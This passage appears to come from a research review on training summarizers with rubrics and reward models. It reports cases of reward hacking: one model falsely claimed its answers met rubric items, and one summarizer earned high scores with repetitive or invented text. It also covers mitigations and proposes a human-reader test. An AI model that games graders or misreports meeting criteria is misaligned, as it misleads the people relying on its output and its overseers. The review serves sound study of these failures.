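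- **Requiring evidence.** In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers regraded the answers and removed credit unless the grader could quote text that met the item. FineSurE's sentence numbers could serve a similar purpose if a second model checked them.
- **Repairing the list first.** *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training begins.

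Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert checklists for following instructions raised its average score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. What the checklist contains and how its items are combined probably matter more than whether a checklist is used.

Summarizers have exploited other kinds of reward. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that produced repetitive or invented text and still got high scores from the model teaching it. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward was how well a summary of a person's data helped predict that person's actions. The summaries focused on past activities and left out most of the content from other sources.

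None of these studies shows a case where training a summarizer on key facts raised its scores but human readers found its summaries no better. Liu and colleagues' conciseness results come closest, but they show a disagreement between two automatic judges. Even the question-answering studies relied on models to judge the answers. Researchers could test for this by training a summarizer on completeness and asking people who need the information to compare its summaries with the original model's. These readers would not see the list of key facts or know which model wrote each summary.
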